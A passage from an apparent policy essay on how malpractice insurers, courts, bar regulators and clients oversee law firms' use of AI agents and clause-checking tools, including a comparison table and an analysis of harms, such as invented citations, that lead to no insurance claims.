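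Suppose a tool that looks for missing clauses costs $5 per contract. In one contract out of 1,000, it finds a gap that the lawyer would have overlooked, saving the client $20,000. The tool therefore prevents an expected loss of $20 per contract. A client who lost money because of such a gap could reasonably ask why the firm hadn't used the tool.

This argument supports using AI as a second reader much more than using agents without review. Law students who checked debt cases with an AI assistant were more accurate than those without one, but a lawyer still has to decide what to do about any gap the tool finds. The argument also depends on good evidence that the tool works on the kind of contract in dispute. For now, a lawyer who carefully reviews contracts without AI is probably safe.

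Insurers could speed up the change. If most of them started recommending a clause checker, the client's lawyer could cite the recommendation as evidence of what careful firms do. A firm could then be negligent for not using the tool. But if the firm used it and had a policy with a broad AI exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for a mistake that both the tool and the lawyer missed.

### Courts, regulators and clients

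Others besides insurers can make a firm supervise its AI agents. The table compares how each overseer usually learns of a problem and what each tends to miss.

| Overseer | How it learns of a problem | Strongest response | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | An application, a report from the firm or a claim | Refusing cover | Harm that leads to no claim |
| Court | An opponent or judge checks a filing | Sanctions, or removing the lawyer from the case | Contracts, wills and private advice |
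| Bar regulator | Usually a complaint or a court's referral | Ending the lawyer's right to practise | Errors that nobody reports |
| Client | Its own staff review the work or question the firm | Taking its work elsewhere | Errors it lacks the expertise to see |

Courts have been the most visible overseers of legal AI so far. A judge can act within days, while an insurer may not hear about a bad contract until years later. But most American sanctions for invented citations are small, and courts normally don't see the emails an agent sends during a negotiation.

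Unlike insurers, bar regulators can set rules for every lawyer in the state, insured or not. A firm in California can't escape the state bar's guidance on agents by changing insurers. But regulators rarely inspect a firm before something goes wrong, so they have as much trouble as insurers finding out whether anyone follows the guidance.

Large clients may be the strictest overseers. Many companies give their law firms written rules, often called outside counsel guidelines, and can use them to require consent before a firm uses AI on their work. A bank could require a named lawyer to approve everything an agent sends, ask for the agent's log, and move its business if a firm refuses. Its in-house lawyers can also judge the work. A family that hires a lawyer to write a will can do none of this. The case for insurer oversight is therefore strongest for clients with little bargaining power, but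 small firms, which serve many of these clients, get the least attention from insurers.

These overseers can also reinforce each other. If California's bar disciplined a lawyer over an unreviewed agent, insurers would have more reason to ask about approval settings. If a large client demanded logs, the firm could show the same logs to its insurer with little extra work.

### Harms that nobody claims for

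Insurers mainly respond to harm that somebody can make them pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on advanced AI models, arguing that insurance alone wouldn't make companies bear the costs they impose on others because insurance probably won't work without liability. Clients can already sue law firms for negligence, so malpractice insurers have a reason to prevent many AI errors, but they have much less reason to prevent errors that are unlikely to lead to claims.

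Wasted court time is the clearest example. When a lawyer files a brief with six invented cases, a clerk may spend a day looking for them while other people's cases wait. None of those people will sue the lawyer. The judge may fine the lawyer, but malpractice policies commonly exclude sanctions, so the insurer usually doesn't pay the fine either. As with guns, the exclusion removes the insurer's direct interest in preventing the harm. Insurers still warn lawyers about invented citations because a firm that files them may also make costlier mistakes.

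Other people can suffer too. An opponent may have to pay its own lawyers to expose the fake cases. A tenant may move out because an agent wrote to her about a rule that doesn't exist, and she may have no practical way to recover anything from the landlord's lawyer. If judges or other lawyers repeat an invented case before anyone notices, people outside the original dispute may rely on it.

Many clients with a good claim never make one. They may not discover the mistake, or the loss may be too small to justify hiring another lawyer. Medicine has the same problem on a large scale. Baker and Swedloff cite research finding that hospitals bore only 22% of the costs of the injuries they caused. Because so few injured patients make claims, preventing injuries prevents far fewer claims than injuries. Historically, medical malpractice insurers put more effort into promoting laws that made it harder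 for patients to sue than into patient safety. Legal malpractice insurers could be tempted to do the same if AI claims become expensive.

*The Dark Side of Insurance* takes this suspicion further, arguing that each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers reduce their risks, but that insurers as a group need risk to continue because nobody would buy insurance without it. This is partly true, but malpractice insurers that compete as hard as they do now would find it difficult to act on that shared interest, and lawyers will make enough mistakes to sustain demand for insurance anyway.

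Unclaimed losses can change whether review is worthwhile. Suppose review at the high-volume firm cost $280,000 a year instead of $200,000. It would prevent $240,000 in claims, so the firm and its insurer would both prefer to skip it, and no discount could make it worthwhile for both. But if for every client who claims, another loses $60,000 and never finds out why, review would prevent $480,000 in losses, and clients as a whole would be much better off with it. A regulator could require review, or clients could insist on it, but the insurer would have no financial reason to.
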